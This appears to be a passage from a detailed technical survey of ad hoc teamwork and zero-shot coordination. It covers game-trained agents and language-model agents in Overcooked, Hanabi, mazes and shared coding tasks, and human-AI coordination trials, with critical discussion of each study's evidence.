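The agents had learned something about cooking. In one of the kitchens where only some positions reveal the recipe, they averaged 5.5 and 9.1 points, while an agent that moved at random averaged 0.2. In another, they averaged −7.9 and −15.9 while the random agent averaged 0, presumably because they delivered wrong dishes and it delivered nothing. In kitchens that were also new to them, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, below the random agent's 8.0.

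Jing and colleagues tried several remedies. They showed the networks their partner's actions, made the networks larger, added a recurrent memory, let the networks read up to 10,000 steps of history (all 100 games), and trained another network directly to earn more reward. Some of these changes raised scores in some kitchens, but none produced steady improvement during play.

A flat curve does not always mean that an agent failed to adapt. In four of the six kitchens, the most capable partners did nearly all the work, as the second section explained, so the networks had little left to gain. This can't explain the flat curves in kitchens where the networks lost points. Jing and colleagues report similar failures with new partners trained with reinforcement learning, so the problem is not limited to hand-written partners.

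Together, these experiments show that agents can recognise familiar kinds of partner and choose a suitable response, but there is little evidence that they can work out how to respond to a kind they have never trained with.

### Few-shot coordination

Tests of zero-shot coordination measure only how well an agent plays with a partner it has just met. In few-shot coordination, the agent may use a small amount of experience with its partner, or data about that partner, to coordinate better. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) applies this idea to Hanabi and measures how quickly an agent recovers after it gets a new partner.

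How quickly an agent adapts matters because the best agent for one game may not be the best for twenty. Suppose agent A scores 12 with a new partner in every game. Agent B scores 6 in its first game, improves by 3 points per game until it reaches 18 in the fifth, and then stays at 18. B's total is lower than A's for the first four games, equal at 60 points after the fifth, and 90 points higher after the twentieth. A zero-shot test would rank A first and a test of fully adapted agents would rank B first, but neither would show that B needs five games to catch up.

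*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gives an agent's developers a small sample of data beforehand, then has the agent play Hanabi with bots that stand in for people. The bots do not adapt to the agent. This makes the test easier to repeat, but it leaves out two players adjusting to each other, which caused so much trouble for the followers in ConventionPlay's matching game.

### Larger and changing teams

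Type inference takes more computation with every extra teammate. With five types and four teammates, there are $5^4 = 625$ possible teams. An agent can track each teammate separately, which requires only 20 probabilities, but planning is still slow because the agent must consider combinations of their actions. Tisnikar and colleagues name this as a limit of their method, since the computation needed for joint planning grows exponentially with the number of agents.

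In an open team, members can also join or leave during the task. An ordinary network expects an input of fixed size, so one built for three teammates has no place for a fourth. Graph-based policies avoid this by treating each player as a node and each pair of players as a link. For example, such a policy can estimate the value of the team's joint action $a$ as

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_i Q_i(s, a_i) + \sum_{i<j} Q_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j)$$

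The first sum measures what each player's action contributes by itself, and the second measures how well each pair of actions fits together. One network can calculate all the single terms and another all the pair terms. A team of three has three of each. If two more players join, the same networks calculate five single terms and ten pair terms. The agent then predicts what its teammates will do and chooses the action with the highest average value. This form leaves out effects that need three players at once, such as lifting a table that is too heavy for two. Mirsky and colleagues list graph-based policy learning (GPL) as a method suited to open teams.

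In all these cases the designer controls one agent. N-agent ad hoc teamwork covers cases where the designer controls several, as when a company might send several robots to join a larger group. The robots must work well with one another and with unfamiliar teammates at the same time.

*Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends Overcooked to any number of cooks. Its training method, N-XPlay, combines self-play with population training. In a team of $N$ cooks, $X$ come from a fixed population and the other $N - X$ are copies of the agent in training. With $N = 5$ and $X = 2$, for example, three copies of the agent play with two members of the population.

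The experiments compared N-XPlay with ordinary self-play in teams of two, three and five cooks. In teams of two, self-play did better when both cooks were copies of the same agent, but N-XPlay did better with an unfamiliar partner in two of the kitchens. In teams of three with one or two unfamiliar partners, the best version was the one that had trained with that number of unfamiliar partners. In teams of five, N-XPlay did better than self-play only when at least three of the cooks were unfamiliar.

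Abderezaei and colleagues explain that when most of the team are copies of a self-play agent, those copies can often do the whole job themselves. The unfamiliar partners then matter only if the kitchen forces the two groups to cooperate. In one five-player kitchen where the cooks could work independently, self-play did well regardless of how many partners were unfamiliar. The overall comparison also somewhat favours N-XPlay, because the comparison uses the best-performing version of that method.

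## Language-model agents paired with other models

A language model is a program that learns to write from a large body of text. To use one as an agent, a developer gives it a written task description and lets it choose actions or send messages. Most agents in the earlier sections needed millions of practice steps and could communicate only through their moves. Two language models can start without practice and, if the task allows it, agree on a plan in plain English. They learned from much of the same text, so they may share human habits such as reading a map from the top left. But companies have mostly tuned them to help users, and seldom to work with another company's model.

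The models in the maze, coding and Hanabi experiments below all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### What self-play means for a language model

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* maps the measures from the second section onto language models roughly as follows:

| Trained game agents | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| An agent with a copy of itself | Two copies of one model |
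| Agents from separate runs of one algorithm | Two programs that one model wrote on separate occasions |
| Agents from different algorithms | Two different models |

Pairing language models is only analogous to pairing game-playing agents. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can settle on different plans. Different models may also be less independent than different game-playing algorithms, because their training texts overlap and companies train some small models on the output of larger ones. Finally, a language model's instructions are effectively part of the agent, because a developer can change the model's behavior considerably by rewriting them.

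### The collaboration gap

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025). Each maze is a 6 × 6 grid of text symbols, with a route of seven to nine steps on average. Two agents each receive a copy with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move before it counts, and they have 50 messages in total. Nobody tells them how to describe a position or who should lead. Another model, GPT-4.1, then reads the conversation and extracts the route, which a program checks against the real maze.

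If $a$ is the length of the shortest route and $b$ is the distance still to go when the agents stop, their score is

$$\frac{a - b}{a}$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, so even pairs that get lost can receive substantial credit. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1 per cent of their attempts.

To separate failure at the task from failure to collaborate, Davidson and colleagues gave each model the same kind of maze in three ways:

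- alone, with the whole map;
- alone, with both half-maps;
- with a copy of itself, each holding one half-map.

If a model scores lower with two half-maps than with the whole map, it has trouble combining information. If it scores lower still when a copy of itself holds one of the halves, the further drop is due to splitting the map between partners. With the whole map, about half the models were nearly perfect. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and nearly all did worse when paired with a copy. GPT-4.1 mini and the stronger model o3 could both solve mazes alone, but pairs of o3 scored 0.88, while pairs of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39.

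The comparison is imperfect because a model working alone could review its answer before submitting it, while a pair had to keep track of its position through a long conversation. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing track, which isn't strictly a failure to communicate.

GPT-5, the best model, had almost no gap. Two copies of it scored 0.99, and Davidson and colleagues trace the few failures to the program that read the routes. Two copies of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller version, scored 0.38.

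### Does a different partner make things worse?

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models and tested each pairing on at least 50 mazes. The table shows four models from four companies. Each row gives the model that speaks first, and the diagonal shows how each model scored with a copy of itself.

| Speaks first | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
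| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The four pairings of a model with its own copy average 0.67, and the twelve mixed pairs average 0.74. Each model speaks first and second equally often in both averages, so differences in ability have little effect on the comparison. By this measure, the models did no worse with a different model than with a copy of themselves.

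The advantage for mixed pairs comes from Claude Sonnet 4, whose score with its copy is probably too low. Its copies sometimes explored the maze separately, which the scoring program could not track. Without Claude, the averages are 0.74 for pairs of copies and 0.75 for mixed pairs. The averages are also close for four OpenAI models with a full set of pairings, at 0.67 for pairs of copies and 0.69 for mixed pairs.

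The collaboration gap therefore differs from the gap between self-play and cross-play. SAD agents in Hanabi lost over 20 points with partners from other training runs because each run had its own signaling code. These language models already had trouble working with copies of themselves, and a new partner made this only slightly worse, likely in part because the models could explain their conventions in words.

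Averages can hide pairs that coordinate badly, though. Grok 3 scored 0.41 when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 with its own copy. When the two models were paired with each other, they scored 0.42 if Grok 3 opened the conversation, but 0.16 if GPT-4.1 mini did, and in that order they never reached the goal.

Models may also work better with partners from their own family. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with a copy of itself and about the same with GPT-4.1, but between 0.61 and 0.71 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is also much better than GPT-4.1 at the task. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* similarly found that when Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models had to match choices without talking, teams from one family did better.

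### Why the first message matters

Many results depended on which model spoke first. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 opens by defining a coordinate system, confirming the starting position, asking for the missing cells and suggesting what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini's opening message explains little beyond the map symbols. When o3 replied to such a message, it partly copied the weaker model's style and planned only a step or two ahead.

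A misunderstanding can persist when agents open a conversation vaguely. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, neither agent stated its coordinate convention, though one sentence would have been enough. The first wrote positions as (row, column), and the second read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so they did not reveal the mistake.

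Davidson and colleagues call establishing such shared meanings "grounding". They had language models label 50 conversations for each of 53 pairings and gave each conversation a grounding score from 0 to 1. The score reflected whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and tried to merge them, and how early they did so. Across pairings, its correlation with the maze score was 0.69. Planning more than three moves ahead was associated with a gain of about 0.24 when grounding was complete, but no gain when there was no grounding. These are correlations, and they may arise because better models do more of everything that helps.

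The proposed remedy, relay inference, tests the idea more directly. A strong model writes the opening, and a weaker one then takes its place. One opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have passed on a finished route. When two weak models started the conversation and o3 joined later, o3 helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

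This is cheap because a company would pay for the strong model only briefly. However, it gives the weaker model a format to follow rather than making it a better collaborator, and it works best for the agent that speaks first.

### Shared coding tasks

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination in software development. Each of its 652 tasks consists of an open-source project and two features to add to it. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. Two agents each add one feature, working in separate copies of the project. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files. When both finish, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

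Khatua and colleagues compared pairs of agents with a single agent that builds both features. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 68.6 per cent for two agents to 46.5 per cent for three and 30.0 per cent for four.

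The single-agent baseline shows that the pairs did not fail merely because the features were too hard to write. But it doesn't isolate the effect of communication as well as the maze study did, because the single agent also has all its work in one place. A closer comparison would have one agent build the two features in separate copies and merge them without looking.

When Khatua and colleagues turned off the messages between agents, the success rate did not change significantly. The messages did reduce the number of conflicts when the program merged the two sets of changes. If an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4 per cent of merges had conflicts, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise.

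Agents used messages fairly well to agree on who would edit which lines, but less well to agree on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to look for causes:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| An agent acted as if its partner's announced work did not exist | 42% |
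| An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Questions went unanswered or information was not shared | 26% |

In about three-quarters of these cases, then, the problem was how an agent handled a plan or promise after someone had stated it, which better wording in the first message would not fix.

All the published success rates are for copies of the same model working together. The benchmark can also pair different models, which doubles the number of tasks because either model can take either feature. The results so far show that coding agents struggle with a partner, but not whether a different model is a worse partner than a copy.

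### Language models in Hanabi

Hanabi restricts communication to hints, so language models can't explain their conventions. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. They used three kinds of instructions:

- Watson gives the current state of the game, the other players' cards and what the hints have directly revealed.
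- Sherlock adds a list of what each card could still be, worked out by the game software, along with advice on strategy and an instruction to calculate probabilities.
- Mycroft takes away the software's deductions. The model has to write its own notes about what everyone knows and reads them again on its next turn.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored more than 13 out of 25 even with Watson, while other models scored below 10. The best averages were between 15 and 18, and Grok 3 mini averaged 18.0 with three players and Sherlock. Teams that ran out of lives kept their points.

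In the memory test, the models scored lower when they had to keep their own notes, a weakness that has little to do with their partners. Compared with Sherlock, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok 3 mini about 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each.

Instructions affected the results as much as the choice of model did. DeepSeek R1 scored 6 in the two-player game on an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. Sherlock's extra detail helped most reasoning models but lowered the scores of nearly all the others, by about 4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

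Agents trained for the game score about 24 in two-player self-play. Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 scores of human games from BoardGameGeek, and the best language models scored near the 25th percentile. The first level of Off-Belief Learning, which uses no conventions, scored about 20.9 with two players. The language models scored lower than that, so much of their shortfall must come from mistakes in tracking and using plain facts.

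In the one test of mixed teams, Ramesh and colleagues put a single Grok 3 mini in teams that otherwise consisted of o4-mini, using the Mycroft instructions. Teams of only Grok 3 mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with game-trained agents, whose scores collapse with unfamiliar partners.

The contrast is real, but two things other than skill at working with a stranger could explain it. Agents with few private codes have little to misunderstand, as with the Rainbow agents in the second section. Grok 3 mini also kept more accurate notes than o4-mini, so it would have raised the team's score simply by making fewer mistakes. The test covered only one combination of models, which isn't enough to separate these effects from that skill, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

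Training on the game can improve play. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, using another model's ratings of possible moves. With Sherlock, its score rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini. Its success rate also rose, from about 61 to 72 per cent, in a different game where ten copies each propose a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. In both games it played with copies of itself, so it's unclear whether it would also improve with other models as partners.

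### When the models can't explain themselves

The cat-or-dog game avoids nearly all these difficulties. Players have almost nothing to remember, and Alice only has to decide whether to trust the light or give up 5 points to remove the barrier. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested models that were given a description of the game and told to do well with unfamiliar partners.

Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean "cat" and worked well with copies of itself. In a game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that the choice was arbitrary but used that meaning anyway. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as "dog" and called this the natural convention. Mixed pairs averaged well below the 5 points guaranteed by removing the barrier. The same pattern occurs in self-play training, and it appeared here because the models could not exchange messages about what the light meant.

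Some models did not use a consistent code. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution that larger models missed. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the description into German, changed several models' behavior, although the rewards stayed the same.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The game requires so little skill that these failures are good evidence of a problem separate from general ability. But the failures don't show whether a model misjudges its partner or fails to notice that no convention exists.

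In this game, GPT-5.2 did worse when it knew that its partner was a copy. Without that information, it removed the barrier about 75 per cent of the time. With it, the model did so about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal.

Copies do better when they only need to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model each made a single choice at the same time, without communicating. In most types of two-player game, several models beat the Nash baseline, the score expected from players at an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own choice. The open-weight models fell below it in games that required different choices. This makes sense because copies that reason in the same way will tend to reach the same answer. Larger teams were much less reliable, and bigger models were not consistently better.

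Different models can also make matching choices because they share a bias. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a game where two players want to attend the same event, but one prefers opera and the other football. In eleven of twelve pairings, both models mostly or always chose opera. Opera was both the first player's favourite and the first option listed, so either fact could have made it the focal point.

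*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* proposes a remedy in which every agent receives a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles for working with an unknown partner. Agents given this text consistently removed the barrier in the cat-or-dog game and scored 5.

Companies would have to agree on the text beforehand. Treutlein and colleagues would presumably accept a text that contains only general principles, since they allow designers to share high-level ideas, but not one that says "light on" means "cat". The paper also tries texts that a program discovers automatically, which sometimes work better than hand-written ones. Arbitrary conventions may be harder to keep out of these texts, because the program selects wording only by whether it raises the score.

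## How well trained agents score with human partners

People make mistakes that a copy of the trained agent would never make. These mistakes help the agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a shared task, especially if it relied on its partner to choose well. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the branch that earns 8 points if both players choose well, but gets 1 when its human partner doesn't.

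### Self-play agents and people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version of Overcooked to test this. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They then trained a network on each half to predict a person's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning. They used one network as a training partner for a new agent and the other in place of a person in tests.

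They then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three agents: a self-play agent, an agent trained within a population of other learning agents, or the agent trained with the human model. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it scored higher than pairs of people.

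In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on everyone circulating in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way.

The human model helped less with real people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn to work around an awkward agent. In the smallest kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to stay out of the way. The stand-in could not learn, so tests with it underestimated how well self-play agents work with people.

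The human model may also have helped because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it practises in more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the whole explanation but proposed testing it by training one agent in many different kitchens. Jha and colleagues later did this without human data, and their agent coordinated well with unfamiliar agents. Some of the improvement in 2019 may therefore have come from wider practice rather than knowledge about people.

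### The Other-Play trial

In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, and knew nothing about either agent. Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with the Other-Play agent and the other with the self-play agent.

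| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (standard error) | 15.75 (1.23) | 9.15 (1.18) |
| Games lost by running out of lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks with the higher score | 15 | 3 |

The agents tied on the other two decks. If they were equally good, the Other-Play agent would win at least 15 of the 18 untied decks only about four times in a thousand.

This is good evidence that one agent did better than the other with players like these, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. If the two averages are independent, the difference of 6.6 points has a standard error of about 1.7, so the data are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 3 to 10 points. The trial also tested only one agent from each method. Hu and colleagues trained the Other-Play agent themselves but downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project with a different training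 set-up. Relabelling the partner may therefore not account for the whole difference.

Teams kept their points when they ran out of lives. Under the published rules, 17 of the self-play agent's 20 games would have scored zero, so its average would have been at most 3.75. The Other-Play agent's average would have been at most 13.75.

This self-play agent had averaged only about a point less than Other-Play agents of this kind in slightly different cross-play tests. With human partners, the gap was more than 6 points, so the self-play agent's high cross-play score did not make it a good partner for people.

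### Fictitious Co-Play with people

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger trial of Fictitious Co-Play, which trains one agent with many self-play partners and their earlier, less skilled versions. They recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked, with partners and kitchens in random order. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup on average than teams with a self-play agent, an agent trained within a population or an agent trained with a human model (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen. As in 2019, training with a human model gave better results with people than self-play did.

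When Strouse and colleagues left the less skilled partners out of training, the agent's scores with people fell significantly. Its scores with artificial partners also fell, from an average of 10.6 deliveries per game to 4.7 with a human stand-in, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. Once training included the less skilled partners, adding partners with different network designs did not help.

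The recordings suggest two possible reasons. People spent much of each game standing still, which a skilled self-play partner hardly ever does. An agent trained only with skilled partners may wait for such a person to move, whereas the Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents in all but one kitchen. Like people, it also used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

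Agents trained with varied artificial partners beat agents trained with a model of human play, but that model learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, compared with half of about 16 in the 2019 study. Training with a better model might have produced better agents, so the trial doesn't show that human data is useless, despite the phrase "without human data" in the paper's title. The one-minute games also gave people little time to adapt to a partner's habits, and such adaptation had helped self-play agents in the 2019 study.

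### Learning from human games

Even a small amount of human data can help if the agent's design already includes knowledge of how people play. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held an internal Hanabi competition in which 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which averaged 16.5 points. An Off-Belief Learning agent averaged about 4 points fewer.

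Cyclone rates each possible move by adding up 12 weighted factors, such as the chance that a card is playable. Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and searched for weights that would reproduce them; the best set matched 64 per cent. He then searched for a second set of weights that scored well when paired with this imitation of himself, and entered Cyclone in the competition with the second set.

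The second version put more weight on discarding than he did, perhaps because it judged better which cards were safe to lose. It also relied less than a self-play version did on the convention that a hint singling out one card means "play it", because people single out unplayable cards more often. The model of one person evidently helped with 21 others, but the 12 factors also helped. Kantack chose them with the help of human players, and they already included common conventions.

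For *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had far more data, about 240,000 two-player games from a website. Their clone of the players correctly predicted 63.6 per cent of human moves and scored an average of 19.72 when paired with itself. A best response trained against the clone, which is the usual next step, can learn strange moves that happen to make the clone play better but would only confuse a person.

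To prevent this, their agent, piKL3, balances the value of a move against how likely a person would be to make it. The basic rule gives action $a$ a probability of

$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid \tau)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(\tau, a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the clone, $\tau$ is what the agent has seen so far and $Q$ is the score it expects after searching ahead. The setting $\lambda$ controls how closely the agent sticks to human play. Suppose the clone would give a certain hint 60 per cent of the time and play a certain card 10 per cent of the time, and the search gives an expected score of 18 points for the hint and 19 for the play. With $\lambda = 1$, the extra point multiplies the weight of playing by about 2.7, but the clone is six times as likely to give the hint, so the agent still favours the hint. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the extra point multiplies the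 weight by about 22,000, and the agent plays the card.

The method uses this idea three times:

1. Copies of the clone search ahead with different values of $\lambda$ and play 250,000 games. A new model learns to imitate these games, and so represents players of different strengths.
2. A second agent trains as a best response to the new model, with a slight preference for moves that people would make.
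3. During a real game, this agent also searches ahead but departs from its trained choice only if another move looks much better. The search is mainly there to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Hu, Wu and colleagues tested piKL3 with 56 people. Each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the clone and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, and the agents paused before moving so that people could not easily tell them from the experts. Lost games scored zero. The table gives average scores by the players' own description of their skill:

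| Players | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The paper claims that piKL3 outperformed the experts as a partner. Its average was 2.6 points higher, but that difference has a standard error of about 1.9 if the two averages are independent, so the evidence is weak. Both agents scored higher than the human experts did with beginners and intermediate players, but human experts scored highest with expert players, probably because experts share well-known conventions from online forums and the training data came from a different site.

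The first experiment does not establish that piKL3 is better than the ordinary best response, because most of piKL3's 0.45-point lead comes from the two newcomers. Hu, Wu and colleagues therefore invited experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. Over more than 110 games with each agent, the experts averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the best response. They reached a perfect 25 in 32 per cent of games with piKL3 and 23 per cent with the best response. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.097 and 0.058).

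These scores are not comparable with those from the Other-Play trial, because the players were different and the earlier teams kept their points after losing.

### Can a stand-in replace a person?

Few projects can collect 240,000 games, and trials with people are slow and costly. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* therefore limits the human data that entrants may use and tests their Hanabi agents with models that stand in for people, trained on a large collection of games from the site hanab.live.

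The public leaderboard gives each agent's mean and median score, which can differ a lot in Hanabi. If a team scores 20 in six games out of ten and zero in the other four, its median is 20 and its mean is 12. In a second contest, entrants predict human moves and are ranked by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the entrant gave to the move the person made. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.5 for the right move scores 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30.

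*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* concludes from its baseline results that coordinating with people remains difficult and that the field needs better ways to use small amounts of human data. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) presents one such method, GAMMA, which uses a small number of human games to adjust a model of simulated partners, then generates training partners from the part of the model that most resembles people.

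Simulated human partners make a test easy to repeat, and they can also rank methods correctly. Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with a human model before the trial with people. Fictitious Co-Play scored highest, and training with a human model beat self-play. Both results held in the later trial.

The scores themselves carry over less well to real people. In the work of Hu, Wu and colleagues, the ordinary best response averaged 23.19 with the clone it had trained with, but 16.73 with people. The best response inside piKL3 averaged about 23 with its own model of people, while the full agent averaged 17.18 with real people. Part of this drop is the usual loss with an unfamiliar partner. A score with a stand-in trained on separate games would already include that loss, but the stand-in could still differ from people in the same ways as the clone.

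*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that learned human models did not cover the full range of human behaviour in Overcooked, as measured by the share of soups that each player delivered and the share of onions that each put in the pot. For example, if some people deliver every soup and others deliver none, but the model always delivers about half, then testing an agent with the model can't show how the agent copes with either extreme. The paper concludes that scores with such models cannot give a comprehensive comparison of methods.

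Stand-ins also usually don't learn as they play, whereas people do. Tests with stand-ins can therefore underrate an inflexible but predictable agent, as Carroll and colleagues found. They can also hide the benefits of an agent that teaches its partner. Stand-ins are useful for ruling out poor agents, but a high score with one still needs checking with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* states that "ultimate validation" of its own stand-ins requires direct play between people and AI.

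### Two people and one machine

Almost all these trials paired one person with one agent. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also tested teams of two people and one agent in Overcooked, which they believe nobody had done before. Of their 30 participants, 10 each played with one agent, and the other 20 played in ten pairs, each with one agent as a third teammate.

Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS) first trains a varied set of teams whose agents earn a bonus when an action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A network then learns to recognise which of these teams a game in progress resembles, and the final agent earns a bonus for moving the game towards the patterns of the better teams. Each person or pair played in three kitchens with agents trained by IBTS and by two of the population methods from earlier sections, MEP and GAMMA.

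IBTS had a significant advantage in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

| Kitchen and team | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In the pipeline kitchen, ingredients must pass through several stages before the team earns anything, so agents that learn only from the final reward rarely discover a good routine. IBTS is meant for this kind of problem. But Sheng and Paleja made twelve comparisons and corrected for only two at a time. Correcting for all twelve would leave one significant result, the one against GAMMA in the pipeline kitchen. The evidence for IBTS on teams with two people is therefore suggestive at best.

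The rules also removed time pressure, because the game advanced only after every player had chosen an action. Participants could not talk. The tests compare the agents with one another, so they do not show how much any agent added to what two people could do by themselves.

Samples of this size are common. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 paid participants played Overcooked with four agents, and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) recruited 40 people. In the 2023 study, eight users also played with a human expert who had practised adapting to different styles. This gives some idea of how much better a partner could be, which comparing agents only with each other can't show.

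### The convention gap

A team's score combines many things, including luck with the cards, and does not show whether players understood each other's hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a measure that comes closer to this. For every card that someone plays in Hanabi, they calculate how likely the play was to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtract the actual failure rate:

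$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability that play $i$ fails, $y_i$ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded, and $N$ is the number of plays.

Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and ranked 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand or the discard pile. That leaves one unseen copy each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the blue 2 and 5, two of the blue 4 and none of the blue 3. Only three of these eight cards, the red 2 and the two blue 4s, would fit a stack, so the predicted probability of failure is 5/8. If players in this position failed only one time in eight, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

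A card's actual failure rate can differ from its literal failure probability because a partner chooses which hints to give. In the example from the section on Off-Belief Learning, this choice raised the chance that a hinted card was playable from 40 to 86 per cent. Such a card has a literal failure probability of 60 per cent but fails only 14 per cent of the time, a gap of 46 points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content and the player uses only what the game has shown.

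They applied the measure to recorded games between people, to games that people played with three AI agents for a 2017 study, and to simulated games between agents with hand-written rules:

| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

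People took risks that would have been reckless if they had relied only on literal information, and they mostly succeeded. The rule-based agents rarely took risks. About 82 per cent of their plays were certain to succeed, and such a play always has a gap of zero.

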